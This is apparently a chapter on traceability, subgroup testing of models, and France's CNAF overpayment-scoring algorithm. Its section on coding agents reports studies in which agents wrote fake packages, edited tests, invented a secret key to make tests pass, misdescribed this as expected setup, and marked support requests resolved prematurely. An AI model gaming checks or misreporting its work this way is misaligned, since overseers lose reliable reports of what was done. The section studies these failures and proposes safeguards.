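The main limit of tracing is that a link can be wrong. *TVR* (Niu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happened in one car project. Engineers had linked 1,320 requirements from drivers, mechanics, regulators and others to 48 more technical ones, all concerning the fault codes that a car records. Two of the researchers checked all 2,132 links and found 219 of them, about 10%, invalid. A link can be invalid because a requirement changed and nobody updated the link, or because an engineer connected the wrong pair.

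The researchers then used a language model to search for missing links. People confirmed 429 of the 502 it proposed and rejected the rest. The project therefore needed at least 2,342 links, and its engineers had recorded 82% of them. These figures come from a single project and cover two types of fault, so they may not hold elsewhere. Still, the car industry has formal standards for traceability, and a data science team recording links for the first time probably won't do better.

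Niu and colleagues also tested whether language models could check existing links. Their method shows a model three valid and three invalid links similar to the one it is checking. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the method was right 98.9% of the time, although calling every link valid would have scored about 90%. Claude 2, given no examples, called almost every link valid, so it scored 90.6% but found only 2.5% of the invalid links. The full method found 93% of them, but only 75% when none of its examples used the same kind of wording as the link it was checking. Newer models would probably do better.

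A better model won't help if it is trained to predict the wrong thing. In this method, the checker asks whether the technical requirement covers the signal or message in the original one, which makes sense for fault codes. In the benefits office, the merged label would pass this check, because "overpaid" covers every case of fraud. The checker also has to ask what else the label covers, which here is 1,600 honest mistakes.

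Software for managing links has similar gaps. Arief and colleagues built a tool that connects requirements to test results automatically, but someone still has to write the links from users' needs to technical requirements by hand, which is where the benefits office's table fails. The tool checks a requirement's phrasing but not its meaning, and it doesn't flag outdated links. An older program, Doorstop, does flag a link when the item above it changes. For a merge, the team would also need a warning when the lower item changes, because a merge changes the label but not the duty above it.

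One simple safeguard is to write a reason beside every link. Holloway and Graydon call the reasoning that connects evidence to a conclusion a "warrant", and they found that the warrants in DO-178C are hard to discern. A link from "overpaid" to a penalty notice looks reasonable in a diagram, but the person who drew it would have trouble completing the sentence "This label justifies a penalty because...".

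### What tracing costs

Niu and colleagues' industrial partner spends several weeks a year checking links by hand. The engineers who write the links do the work now, but auditors and the engineers' successors benefit later, so it isn't surprising that links decay.

Some of this checking is avoidable. The language model method made 24 mistakes on the 2,132 links and a simple measure of text similarity made 292, but they never made a mistake on the same link. An engineer who read only the 316 links on which they disagreed could have caught every error with 15% of the work. (The similarity measure had an unfair advantage, because the researchers chose its cutoff using the same data. A new project would probably miss some errors.)

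Evidence for the benefits of tracing is thinner. Arief and colleagues applied their tool to its own development, with 36 requirements. They added one requirement after an installation error, but the project's history up to that release contains no record of the tool's checks blocking a change. That could mean the developers were careful or the checks made little difference.

Tracing a morally relevant distinction, though, is worth the effort even if it only slightly lowers the chance of misuse. Using the earlier figures, penalising everyone labelled "overpaid" loses 16,000 units, while penalising nobody loses 800. If the trace table and change record take as much work as 100 enquiries at 0.3 units each, they use 30 units. They are worth keeping if they lower the chance of that misuse by at least 30/15,200, or about 0.2 percentage points. This calculation wouldn't justify tracing every choice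 in the project. The office should trace the few duties that treat cases differently and leave the rest to ordinary version control.

### When a coding agent changes the task

AI coding agents now do much of the engineering that these records describe. An agent told to get the benefits model above 95% accuracy could, within minutes, merge two labels in a data-loading script and edit the tests to match, and nobody would remember deciding to merge them.

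*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) studied what agents do when they can't complete a task as given. Each agent had to set up a software project so that its tests would pass, but the project needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to get, for example because it was on a company's private server. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake package or altered the tests, so every pass was a substitution.

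Agents in two existing systems, Repo2Run and SetupX, usually wrote the fake package, and both systems mostly recorded these runs as successes. Adding a rule against this to the prompt helped only somewhat. SetupX agents faked the package in all 16 runs without the rule and in 15 of 24 with it. One agent acknowledged the rule, wrote the fake package anyway, and called this "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". In a different project, where a secret key was missing, the agent invented one and changed the test's expected answer to match it.

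Matter then built a simpler agent and tried several remedies on two models, with 16 impossible runs for each model and remedy.

| What the agent received | Runs faked, Qwen3.5-Plus | Runs faked, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against gaming tests | 16 | 16 |
| The policy and the tool | 16 | 5 |
| The same, with a rule that names fake packages | 2 | 0 |
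| A direct instruction to stop and explain instead of faking | 3 | 0 |
| The direct instruction and the tool, with the run ending after a report | 0 | 0 |

The second-last row is less good than it looks. In the 13 runs where Qwen didn't fake the package, it kept working until it hit the 60-step limit, without reporting the problem. Once it had a reporting tool that ended the run, it reported failure in 15 of 16 runs.

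The surrounding software also mattered. In SetupX, the full remedy cut faked runs from 15 of 16 to 7 when reporting was a text command, and to none when reporting and all other actions were proper tools. In Repo2Run, 13 of 16 runs were still faked with proper tools. The number fell to zero only after Matter also replaced the system's prompt and removed a reminder, repeated at every step, to get the tests to pass. A manager who asks every morning whether accuracy has reached 95% may create the same pressure.

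These experiments are small, with only two models and two impossible projects. Matter also cites a larger experiment by Francesca Gomez (2026), in which a policy and a reporting channel together cut such cheating from 23.6% to 5.3% across eight models, with no detectable loss in completed work. The remedies didn't make Matter's agents give up too easily either. When agents with the remedies had a project they could set up properly, they succeeded every time and never used the reporting tool.

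It is harder to say how often agents substitute tasks in everyday use. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities. They first listed the failures in 120 posts where an agent had handled a task in a way the user hadn't expected, then had a language model search larger samples for other kinds, which gave them 23 categories in seven groups. The model then applied the categories to the whole collection and found 4,367 posts that described at least one such failure. Task substitution isn't a category of its own, but several categories describe parts of it. Departing from an agreed plan made up 11.5% of the 6,623 reported failures, misreporting what the agent had done 10.3%, and passing a check while missing its purpose 1.9%. In one case of the last kind, an agent judged on how quickly it resolved customers'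 support requests began marking them as resolved before the customers had confirmed it.

These shares reflect what people chose to post, and they were unrelated to how common each failure was in a follow-up survey of 73 experienced users. Four of the 17 people who rated "passing the check while missing the point" had experienced it. Both the posts and the survey could understate the problem, since people can't report a substitution they never noticed. The users also tended to expect more severe kinds of failure to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing.

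An agent should therefore have to file a declaration whenever it changes a label set, a target, an evaluation dataset, a test or a pass mark, or replaces something it couldn't obtain. The declaration should give:

- the task as the user set it, and the part the agent couldn't do
- what the agent did instead, with every label, file and test it changed
- the duties and groups of people affected, or a statement that it doesn't know
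- the tests that pass only because of the change
- the uses to avoid until a named person approves the result

For the benefits model, the agent's message might read: "You asked for 95% accuracy with three labels. I reached 91.8%. Merging 'mistake' and 'fraud' gives 96.8%, but makes it impossible to test for honest claimants labelled as frauds. This version should not be used for penalties." The agent should then stop, and the system should list the task as unfinished.

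The office can't rely on the declaration alone, because misreporting is one of the failures users describe most often. Mittal and colleagues recommend giving users evidence from the system itself, so they don't have to depend on the agent's account. The office could store its evaluation labels and tests where the agent can't edit them, and use a separate program to block any release whose label set has changed without an approved change record. Some of these blocks will be unnecessary, but the users in the survey rated needless permission requests among the least serious failures and bypassing a security control among the most serious.

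## Testing a finished system for a missing distinction

Trace links and change records are only as reliable as what people wrote in them, and a team that buys or inherits a system may have none. The team can still test the finished system for two faults. The system may perform badly on a subclass, for instance by missing most overpayments among self-employed claimants. Or it may perform well on every subclass but have no output that expresses a difference the policy depends on. A test that finds one of these faults can miss the other.

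### Good averages and weak subclasses

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) call the presence of unrecognised groups of cases within a category hidden stratification. A model may do much worse on one of these groups than it does on average. Large groups affect the average most, and in medicine the most serious cases are often in small groups.

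The most worrying example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that lets trapped air out of the chest. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a patient with a drain is at almost no further risk from it. In a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, the label "pneumothorax" covers both groups. A widely copied model had an AUC (a ranking measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) of 0.87 overall, 0.94 on patients with drains and 0.77 on patients without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test data had drains, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whose doctors had already found the problem.

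They found weak subclasses in two other collections of X-rays.

| Task | Measure | Whole category | Subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | AUC | 0.87 | With drain 0.94, without drain 0.77 |
| Broken hip | Share detected | 98.1% | Subtle fractures 90.0%, cervical fractures 91.1% |
| Abnormal bone or joint | AUC | 0.91 | Metal implants 0.98, degenerative joint disease 0.76 |

The size of a gap doesn't show how much harm it does. The bone and joint gap is even larger than the one for collapsed lungs, but the researchers doubt it matters much to patients, because degenerative disease is rarely urgent or unexpected.

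A model can perform poorly on a subclass because the subclass is rare, its labels are poor, or its signs are subtle. The original labels marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal. A misleading clue, such as the drain, can also make a model look better on one subclass than on the rest. To isolate the effect of rarity, the researchers removed three-quarters of the dolphins from a training set of everyday photographs. The model's accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, but its accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%.

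The drain problem persists in newer models. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six that learn from images paired with text, and five did better on patients with drains. The size of the gap varies, though. When Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained simple classifiers on the features of one of those six models, AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. A hospital therefore has to measure the gap in its own system.

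### Three ways to look for them

The most direct method, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call schema completion, is to label the test data more finely. An expert lists the subclasses that matter and assigns one to each test case. The training data don't need relabeling. In the invented benefits office, caseworkers would divide the held-out "overpaid" files into mistakes, frauds, official errors and cases where intent is undetermined. The method misses any subclass the expert didn't think of, and the list can go out of date when a new treatment or a new kind of claim appears.

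Testing also depends on what data the institution has kept. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises keeping the background data that identify each subset. If the office deletes the field showing which claimants needed an interpreter, it can't later test the system separately on those claimants.

Subclasses overlap, so one group's poor score may be due to another group that overlaps with it. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* checked for this in mammograms. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, raised the risk of a missed abnormality after the researchers accounted for breast density, race and age. Density and race had no significant association with missed abnormalities.

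Error auditing starts from the model's mistakes. A radiologist reviewed the X-rays that the model had got wrong and noticed that many of the missed collapsed lungs had no drain. The researchers then labelled drains throughout the test set and measured the gap in performance. An auditor doesn't need a list of subclasses in advance, but may overlook one that is very rare or hard to recognise by eye. An audit also can't find a mistake that matches the test labels. If the office's test labels are merged, a fraud that the model calls "overpaid" won't be among the errors the auditor reviews.

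*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) combines this kind of exploration with tests of named subgroups and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. It recommends that users and developers share the work. In the benefits office, staff who answer claimants' complaints may know of failures that the modellers have never seen.

The last method uses an algorithm to search for subclasses. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, before it gives an answer, and the algorithm groups cases with similar features into clusters. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues divided each category into two to five clusters and compared their error rates. For collapsed lungs, drains appeared in 84% of the low-error cluster and 17% of the high-error cluster, so a person looking at the two would probably have spotted the difference. The method failed on the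 bone and joint images. Degenerative disease made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other, although it was 43% of the abnormal cases. An algorithm can find a subclass only if the features separate it from other cases, and a person still has to work out what the cases in a cluster have in common.

### Clustering, then training for the worst group

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) uses clusters to improve a model as well as test it. Its method, GEORGE, needs only the coarse labels.

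1. Train an ordinary model on the coarse labels.
2. Take each training case's features from the layer before the model's answer, and compress them to fewer dimensions.
3. Cluster the cases within each coarse category. The method chooses the number of clusters automatically, then splits them further to catch small groups.
4. Train a new model to do as well as possible on whichever cluster has the highest average loss.
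5. Keep the version of the new model that performs best on its worst cluster in separate validation data.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all cases. Step 4 replaces this with

minimise over h: max over clusters c of (1/n_c) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), taking the sum over the n_c cases in cluster c.

A cluster of 50 cases can therefore influence training as much as a cluster of 5,000. The table gives the score on the weak subclass in four tests.

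| Task | Weak subclass | Ordinary training | GEORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird or water bird | Birds against the other kind's background | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| Digit below 5, or 5 and above | The digit 8, mostly removed from the data | 93.9% | 95.7% |
| Blond hair or not | Blond men | 40.3% | 53.7% |
| Benign or malignant skin lesion (AUC) | Benign lesions that needed a biopsy | 0.875 | 0.876 |

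Overall accuracy fell by only 1.6 points for the birds and 1.1 for hair colour. The headline gain of 22 points comes from the bird task, using validation data in which the rare combinations were more common.

GEORGE did not improve the model's performance on the skin lesions that needed a biopsy. In 70% of runs, however, its clustering isolated a group made up mostly of benign lesions that doctors had needed a biopsy to diagnose. The model did much worse on these lesions, which the overall AUC of 0.957 did not show. Nearly half of the benign images showed a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify.

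The method can fail because small clusters are easy to miss, or because some subclasses resemble the opposite category so closely that no model does well on them. The features may also be unsuitable. For hair colour, training with the true subclass labels reached 89.3% on the worst subclass, while GEORGE reached 53.7%. Features from a different, pretrained model raised GEORGE to 87.3%, but they gave worse results than the usual features on the other three tasks. The clusters can also understate a problem. In the bird task, a model trained in the ordinary way scored 76.8% on the worst cluster but only 63.3% on the worst true subclass.

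If two subclasses have the same distribution of features, clustering can't separate them. Sohoni and colleagues point out that the model must then perform equally well on both, because its answer depends only on the features. This removes the worry about unequal performance, but an office that has to treat the two subclasses differently still can't use the model to tell them apart.

### Newer searches and false alarms

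Recent methods look for groups on which a model performs poorly in larger and messier data. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect enlarged hearts, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. They clustered the images using both the model's predictions and features from a general-purpose image model. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 clusters, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded facts such as age, race or the angle of the X-ray.

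Part of this spread is expected, because a cluster of images with high predicted scores will naturally contain few missed cases and many false alarms. In the worst cluster, for example, the model detected 98% of enlarged hearts but cleared only 2% of the other patients. But some clusters were useful. One contained many patients with pacemakers, and the researchers retrained the model to do better on that cluster without using any pacemaker labels. Its balanced accuracy on pacemaker patients rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. The researchers could not explain every cluster. Two had similar recorded characteristics but differed by 24 percentage points in the share of enlarged hearts detected.

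A simpler search may be enough for benefit files, which consist largely of recorded fields. *FairTree* (2026) describes a method that defines weak groups by the values of such fields, so a caseworker could read a result such as "self-employed claimants under 25".

A search through many groups will probably turn up some that look weak by chance. If the office tests 40 unrelated groups and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, it has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). To reduce this risk, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, split the test data in half. They search one half and compare the gaps they find with gaps between randomly shuffled groups, then use the other half to check the gaps that pass this comparison. In simulations with 41 candidate groups and no real gaps, the search still flagged at least one gap 23% of the time, and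 the second check cut this to 8.5%.

However, the method often fails to confirm real gaps. With 55 to 80 cases in each half, it confirmed a true gap of 15 percentage points in fewer than one simulation in ten. An office that finds no gap in a small test set therefore has little evidence that none exists.

### When the outputs cannot express the difference

The benefits office's first model, which has a single "overpaid" label for honest mistakes and fraud, applies it to 1,500 of the 1,600 honest mistakes and 180 of the 200 frauds. Its recall is 94% on honest mistakes and 90% on frauds, so a search for weak subclasses would find little wrong. GEORGE might raise the recall on frauds, but the office would still get the same answer for a claimant who lied and one who misread the form.

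A matched-pair test can expose a missing distinction. The tester writes two versions of a file that differ only in the relevant fact, runs both through the whole system, and checks whether the system's action changes as the policy requires. Suppose a claimant left £3,000 of wages off her form. One version of her file includes a letter that clearly shows she asked whether the wages count and misunderstood the reply. The other includes a message asking her employer to keep the job secret. The dates and sums are identical. The office should correct the payment in both cases, but only the second version should go to a caseworker who can establish intent.

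If the office treats both versions alike, the tester can look at each step to see where the difference disappeared.

| What the tester finds | Where the fault is |
|---|---|
| The system receives identical inputs for both versions | The data: no field carries the fact |
| The inputs differ, but one label is correct for both | The label set |
| Separate labels exist, but the model gives both versions the same one | The model |
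| The labels differ, but the action is the same | The rules that turn labels into actions |

One well-chosen pair is enough to reveal a fault in the label set, which retraining on the same labels won't fix. Trying such a pair applies the permissibility test to a finished system, and it works even when the seller won't disclose the labels. You need many pairs to measure how often a model misses a fact that its labels can express.

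*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) developed this kind of test for language tasks. Experts made small changes to existing test cases, usually ones that changed the right answer. Each original case and its altered versions form a set, and a model passes the set only if it gets every version right. If only one file in each pair should go to a caseworker, a benefits system that never refers anyone would be right on half the individual files but would fail every pair. For many of the ten datasets studied, one person could write around 1,000 cases in about a week, and models did up to 25% worse on the new cases than on the original tests. The researchers advise against watching a model's answers while writing the cases, since the writer may start tailoring them to that model's quirks. They also warn that, although such a test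 can reveal a fault, passing it doesn't prove that a model has none.

The fact to change should be chosen with care, because its effect can depend on the other facts. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheme that requires applicants to be both resident and employed. Changing the evidence about residence reverses the decision for someone with a job but makes no difference for someone without one. The researchers remove, reverse, weaken or strengthen one piece of evidence at a time and leave the rules and the other facts alone. They also include edits that should not affect the decision, such as a paraphrase or an irrelevant addition. The office needs these controls too, because a model that reacts to any change of wording might appear to have noticed intent. People should decide the right answer for each version, because even the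 best model in the paper's comparison, which the researchers trained themselves, correctly judged whether a piece of evidence could change the decision only 68% of the time.

A test needs to check whether the system acts on the relevant fact, as well as whether it noticed it. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, gave 18 AI systems situations from simulated homes, customer service and other settings, and asked each system both factual questions and what to do next. When the six most accurate systems chose a wrong action, they had answered every factual question correctly in 73–85% of cases. That share is somewhat inflated, because some of the actions counted as wrong were as good as the expected ones. When the researchers changed a policy, systems read the new rule correctly but acted on it in only 22–72% of cases. A benefits assistant might likewise summarise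 a claimant's misunderstanding accurately and still recommend a penalty.

A system still needs testing after its developers add the missing label. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) reports an experiment with Laya, a model that picks from a list of options, each with a name and a definition. Replacing the names with neutral letters but keeping the definitions lowered its accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%. Attaching each name to its neighbour's definition lowered it to 15.5%. A team that adds a "fraud" label and defines it as proven intent may therefore find that the model still uses the meaning it learned for the word. Matched pairs of cases that differ only in whether intent was proven would show this.

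### How many cases a test needs

Matched pairs are invented files, so they don't show how often a system fails in ordinary use. For that, the office needs real cases from the subclass. Let p be the system's true error rate on the subclass. The chance of seeing no errors in n randomly chosen cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, the office needs enough cases that a system with an error rate of 1% would have at most a 5% chance of a clean result:

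0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

That means 299 cases without an error. As a shortcut, n cases without an error show that the error rate is below roughly 3/n. Even if the system got all 40 of the fraud files that the office held back for testing right, this would show only that its error rate is below about 7%. The hip fracture study had 38 subtle fractures, so its figure of 90% is compatible with a true detection rate from about 75% to 97%.

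Three hundred cases is the minimum, and it is enough only if the system makes no errors. With one error, the office needs about 475 cases to support the same claim, and with two, about 630. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.5%, which comfortably meets the standard, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without an error.

Frauds make up 2% of the office's files, so a random sample of 300/0.02 = 15,000 files would contain 300 frauds on average, but fewer than 300 about half the time. To be fairly sure of getting 300, the office would need about 16,500 files. Caseworkers would also have to investigate every file in the sample to identify the frauds. The office has only 10,000 files a year in this example, so it would have to combine several years or look for frauds where they are more common.

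### The biases of targeted sampling

The easiest frauds to collect for a test are those the office has already established. A system trained on past cases will probably detect these more often than the frauds the office missed, so a test built from them would repeat the mistake of testing a collapsed-lung detector on patients who already have chest drains. Choosing files by the system's own fraud score has a similar effect, because it leaves out the frauds that the system scores low.

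Using another model to find the subclass brings in that model's errors. Pedersen and colleagues relied partly on automatic labels for chest drains. Three of the five images they examined by eye had a drain that the labels had missed. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result is a good reason to check a sample of such labels by hand.

A targeted sample also changes the mix of cases. Suppose the office tests its first model with all three labels on 300 frauds and 300 honest mistakes. At the rates measured earlier, the model would label 120 of the frauds and 75 of the mistakes as fraud, so 62% of its fraud labels would be correct. In the office's real files, honest mistakes are eight times as common as frauds, and only 80 of 480 fraud labels, or 17%, are correct. The targeted sample therefore gives a fair estimate of recall but greatly overstates how often a fraud label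 is correct.

The office can correct for much of this if it knows how likely each file was to enter the sample. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 files don't match tax records, and these contain 150 of the 200 frauds. Caseworkers investigate all 1,000 and a random 900 of the other 9,000, which contain 5 of the remaining 50 frauds. The system catches 135 of the 150 frauds in the first group and 1 of the 5 in the second, so its recall in the sample is 136/155, or 88%. But caseworkers investigated only a tenth of the other 9,000 files, so each fraud they found there represents 10. The estimated recall for all the files is therefore (135 + 10)/200, or 72.5%.

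That estimate depends heavily on five files. If the system had caught one more of them, the figure would be 77.5%. The office could reduce the uncertainty by investigating more of the unmarked files, although most will turn out to be correct. It shouldn't skip them to save time, because they are the only part of the test that can include frauds the tax records don't reveal.

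## Reconstructing lost distinctions from the records of real systems

A claimant, a journalist or a judge usually can't run any of these tests, because the institution controls both the system and the files. But they can get press releases, committee minutes, court filings and sometimes source code. These records can still show that a distinction disappeared, roughly when, and whether anyone was harmed as a result.

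### The auditor's sequence

1. Find the stated purpose, in every document where the institution describes the system, and note whom each document was written for.
2. Find the definition of the label or target, in the words given to the people who assigned it.
3. Find out who assigned the labels, and how the labelled cases came to be chosen.
4. Find out what happens to a person after each output, including what staff do in practice.
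5. Date every answer, and start again from the first step whenever one of them changes.

The answers are most useful when compared in pairs. The institution may have substituted an easier task if the stated purpose includes something the label doesn't capture. That substitution may be harming people if the action is harsher than the label can justify. If the team kept a trace table, it will already contain much of this information.

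Without the dates, an auditor of an old system could easily pair a purpose announced in 2010 with a target chosen in 2018, and so describe a system that may never have existed.

Each answer also needs a mark for how well the evidence supports it. A claim is "documented" if it comes from the operator's own records or from an official investigator with access to them. It is "reported" if researchers or journalists saw the records or interviewed the staff. It is "alleged" if it rests on one side's account of a dispute, or on witnesses whose accounts outsiders cannot check. Each claim gets its own mark because a single source can support some claims better than others. For example, a claimant's court brief that quotes the agency is decent evidence of what the agency argued, but much weaker evidence that the agency was wrong.

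### French family benefits: from fraud to overpayment

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF) oversees the local offices, called Cafs, that pay family, housing and low-income benefits to 13.8 million French households. Every month its software scores each household for the risk of an overpayment. Inspectors work from a list sorted by score, highest first.

The score began as a way to find fraud. *Des chiffres et des droits* (Dubois, Paris and Weill, 2018) traces it to an accountant at the Caf of the Gironde, in south-western France, who could have been held responsible for frauds his office failed to detect. The office began experimenting with data mining in 2004. The first models came from a national reference base of 3,000 fraudulent files, which the agency extended in 2006 and 2007.

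In 2009 CNAF began drawing its examples at random from the whole country, 10,500 files a year, and sworn inspectors checked every one. Its statisticians then looked for the characteristics that best predicted an overpayment. Several offices tried the new scores in 2010, and the whole network adopted them in 2011.

Random sampling removed the bias that comes with collecting only known frauds, but it also changed the label from fraud to overpayment. An overpayment, or *indu*, is any money the claimant should not have received. As Dubois and colleagues define it, the term covers delays and mistakes by the agency as well as by claimants, and fraud is the part that the agency considers intentional.

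Later figures suggest that predicting fraud from a random sample would have been hard because the sample would have contained few frauds. In October 2023, answering a written question from the opposition deputy Saintoul (*Contrôle des ayants droits de la CNAF*), the government reported that 740,000 checks in 2021 had found overpayments and that 43,000 of these, about 6%, were fraudulent. The current model was built from 12,000 random files, of which 2,160 (18%) had an overpayment of the kind it predicts. If the same share of those were fraudulent, the sample would contain about 125 frauds, which is very few to build a model on. This is an inference, and nobody at the agency is known to have given it as the reason.

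CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) defines the current target as files containing an overpayment that totals at least €600 and lasted at least six months.

| Period | Files behind the model | What the model looks for |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2007, trial stage | 3,000 fraudulent files, later extended | Files that resemble known frauds |
| From 2009, nationwide in 2011 | 10,500 random files a year | An overpayment lasting more than six months |
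| Late 2019 to 2025 | Files from October 2015 to March 2017 | An overpayment of at least €600 lasting at least six months |
| From January 2026 | 12,000 random files from October 2021 to March 2023 | The same |

CNAF says the six-month minimum spares households whose overpayment would have been resolved without an inspection. It says it left underpayments out of the target because claimants and offices correct most of them anyway: after two years only 10% remain uncorrected, against 60% of overpayments. This is a sensible argument about where inspectors' time is best spent, but a person who has received too little for two years still gets no score that would lead anyone to check her file. According to CNAF's *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données* (2025), when members of its ethics committee asked about this, CNAF's director answered that the agency was preparing a separate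 model to help people claim one of the benefits they were missing.

The target does not depend on intent. It includes both a claimant who hid a salary for a year and one who didn't realise that her 20-year-old son's wages counted. CNAF's own commentary on the model's variables mostly explains honest mistakes, and a model of deceit would need different explanations. Having a partner without a job multiplies the odds of being in the target by 1.3, which CNAF attributes to people forgetting to report that the partner has gone back to work. Having a professional guardian multiplies the odds by 0.3, because someone is helping with the forms. Households with no income rank lower than those with a small, irregular income, because they have less to get wrong.

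One new variable doesn't distinguish claimants who understate their income from those who correct an employer's mistake. Since a recent reform, claimants for two of the benefits receive an income declaration that the agency has already filled in from employers' data and invites them to correct. The variable applies if a household has lowered the figure in at least two quarterly declarations, by more than €150 a month on average, and the specialist unit hasn't verified the change. It multiplies the household's odds of being in the target by 2.9, which raises an 18% chance to about 39%.

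### Is it an anti-fraud tool?

La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group critical of the algorithm, argues in *CAF* that officials justified it as part of the fight against fraud but trained it to predict overpayments. The group says overpayments are concentrated among people on minimum benefits because the rules for those benefits are so complicated. It cites a 2010 opinion from the CNIL, France's data protection authority, which described a tool for finding correlations between high-risk files and called these "typical fraudulent behavior".

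CNAF responds that, apart from cases picked by a national unit for high-stakes fraud, all its checks look for errors in declarations and not for fraud, even if some of them uncover it. A press release the agency issued in 2022, before the lawsuit, similarly described the aim as detecting behaviour that "may represent an error", along with inconsistent situations that could lead to overpayment; it is quoted in the complaint published by Amnesty International (2024). In its reply to Saintoul, the government took a position between the two, describing the targeting of files likely to contain errors, "voire de fraudes" (or even frauds).

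Both sides are partly right, depending on the date. In 2010 the regulator described the files as typical of fraud, a year after the agency had begun building models from overpayments in random samples. That is good evidence of a mismatch between purpose and target when the system went national, though it comes from a single phrase quoted by a party to the dispute. The accusation is weaker against the version introduced in 2026, because CNAF now publishes both the purpose and the target, and they match.

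The 2024 figures fit the agency's account better than the critics', but not perfectly. Of the 166,000 checks that the score prompted, 7%, or roughly 11,600, ended in a finding of fraud. The other 154,000 include honest mistakes, underpayments and files with nothing wrong. The 7% does not measure the model's accuracy as a fraud detector, because the model was not built to find fraud. Yet the same checks produced 26% of all the frauds that the Cafs detected that year, second only to the specialist unit's 30%, so the agency has some interest in the fraud that the model helps it find.

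The 7% also depends on who decides what counts as intentional. CNAF refers to a formal procedure for deciding this. La Quadrature du Net points to testimony, gathered by claimants' groups and the national rights ombudsman, that offices wrongly reclassified unintentional errors as fraud. If that happened often, the true share is below 7%. The true share could also be higher, because some people who lied will have persuaded the inspector that they were confused.

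### What a check is like

The merged target can be harmless if the check itself is neutral. Here the evidence is less comfortable for the agency.

Dubois and colleagues interviewed 22 staff in connection with two local offices and accompanied inspectors on home visits. The inspectors knew that a file had ranked high but not why. The agency also set them fraud targets with the help of the same data mining. As a result, they tended to presume fraud when a file was selected and to conduct the enquiry accordingly, although to the statistics department the label meant that the claimant had probably been overpaid. They also gradually stopped giving claimants advice during visits.

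The researchers' own wording shows how easy it is to confuse overpayments with fraud. They describe models that predict overpayments, but then explain the inspectors' attitude partly by saying that the targets are designed to detect fraud.

Those interviews took place in two offices before 2018, so they can't show how inspectors behave now. CNAF says that it is making inspectors aware of the new model's possible biases, which is a different problem from presuming guilt. The intrusiveness of the checks matters too. CNAF says that a third of the checks were home visits. It also says that the checks made up 46% of the 91,000 home visits that year, or about 42,000, which would be a quarter of the checks. An auditor should report both figures and ask which is right.

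The choice of target also affects who gets checked. According to CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), 31% of single-parent households have a long overpayment, compared with 18% of all households, and they account for 27% of the files in the target. These figures imply that about 16% of claimant households have a single parent. Under the model in use until the end of 2025, single-parent households made up 49% of the top 1% of scores. They were thus 1.7 times as likely as the average household to have such an overpayment, but three times as common at the top of the list as in the population. Ranking turns a moderate difference in average risk into a large one among the highest scores, which are the files inspectors open. The working group expected the share of single-parent households to fall to 40–43% if the agency checked five times as many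 households.

A different target might have produced a different list, but nobody knows how different. The working group recorded that trying another threshold, such as €1,000, would mean building a complete new model, which it judged a disproportionate amount of work. That is true of a finished model, but the current one is a logistic regression, a simple formula with 17 variables in its main version, and refitting it to a €1,000 target would give a first idea of which households would change places on the list. It would be even more useful to know how the 2,160 target files in the random sample divide between deceit, misunderstanding and the agency's own mistakes, and inspectors have already reviewed all of those files.

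### The case before the Conseil d'État

On 15 October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and fourteen other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring, as Amnesty International's *France* (2024) announced. They are formally challenging CNAF's refusal, by silence, to withdraw the system. A later filing published by the social workers' association ANAS dates that refusal to 16 September 2024. La Quadrature du Net (2026) reports that ten more organisations have since joined and that the rights ombudsman has sent the court an opinion supporting the charge of discrimination.

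The arguments are about data protection and discrimination, and the most detailed account of them is one-sided. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026) argues that the score is itself an automated decision under European law, because it largely determines who gets checked. CNAF replies that an inspector decides. The minutes of CNAF's own working group support both positions. Inspectors checked almost all the files with scores in the top 1%, but left 37% of files with a score of 0.9 or more unchecked for at least twelve months.

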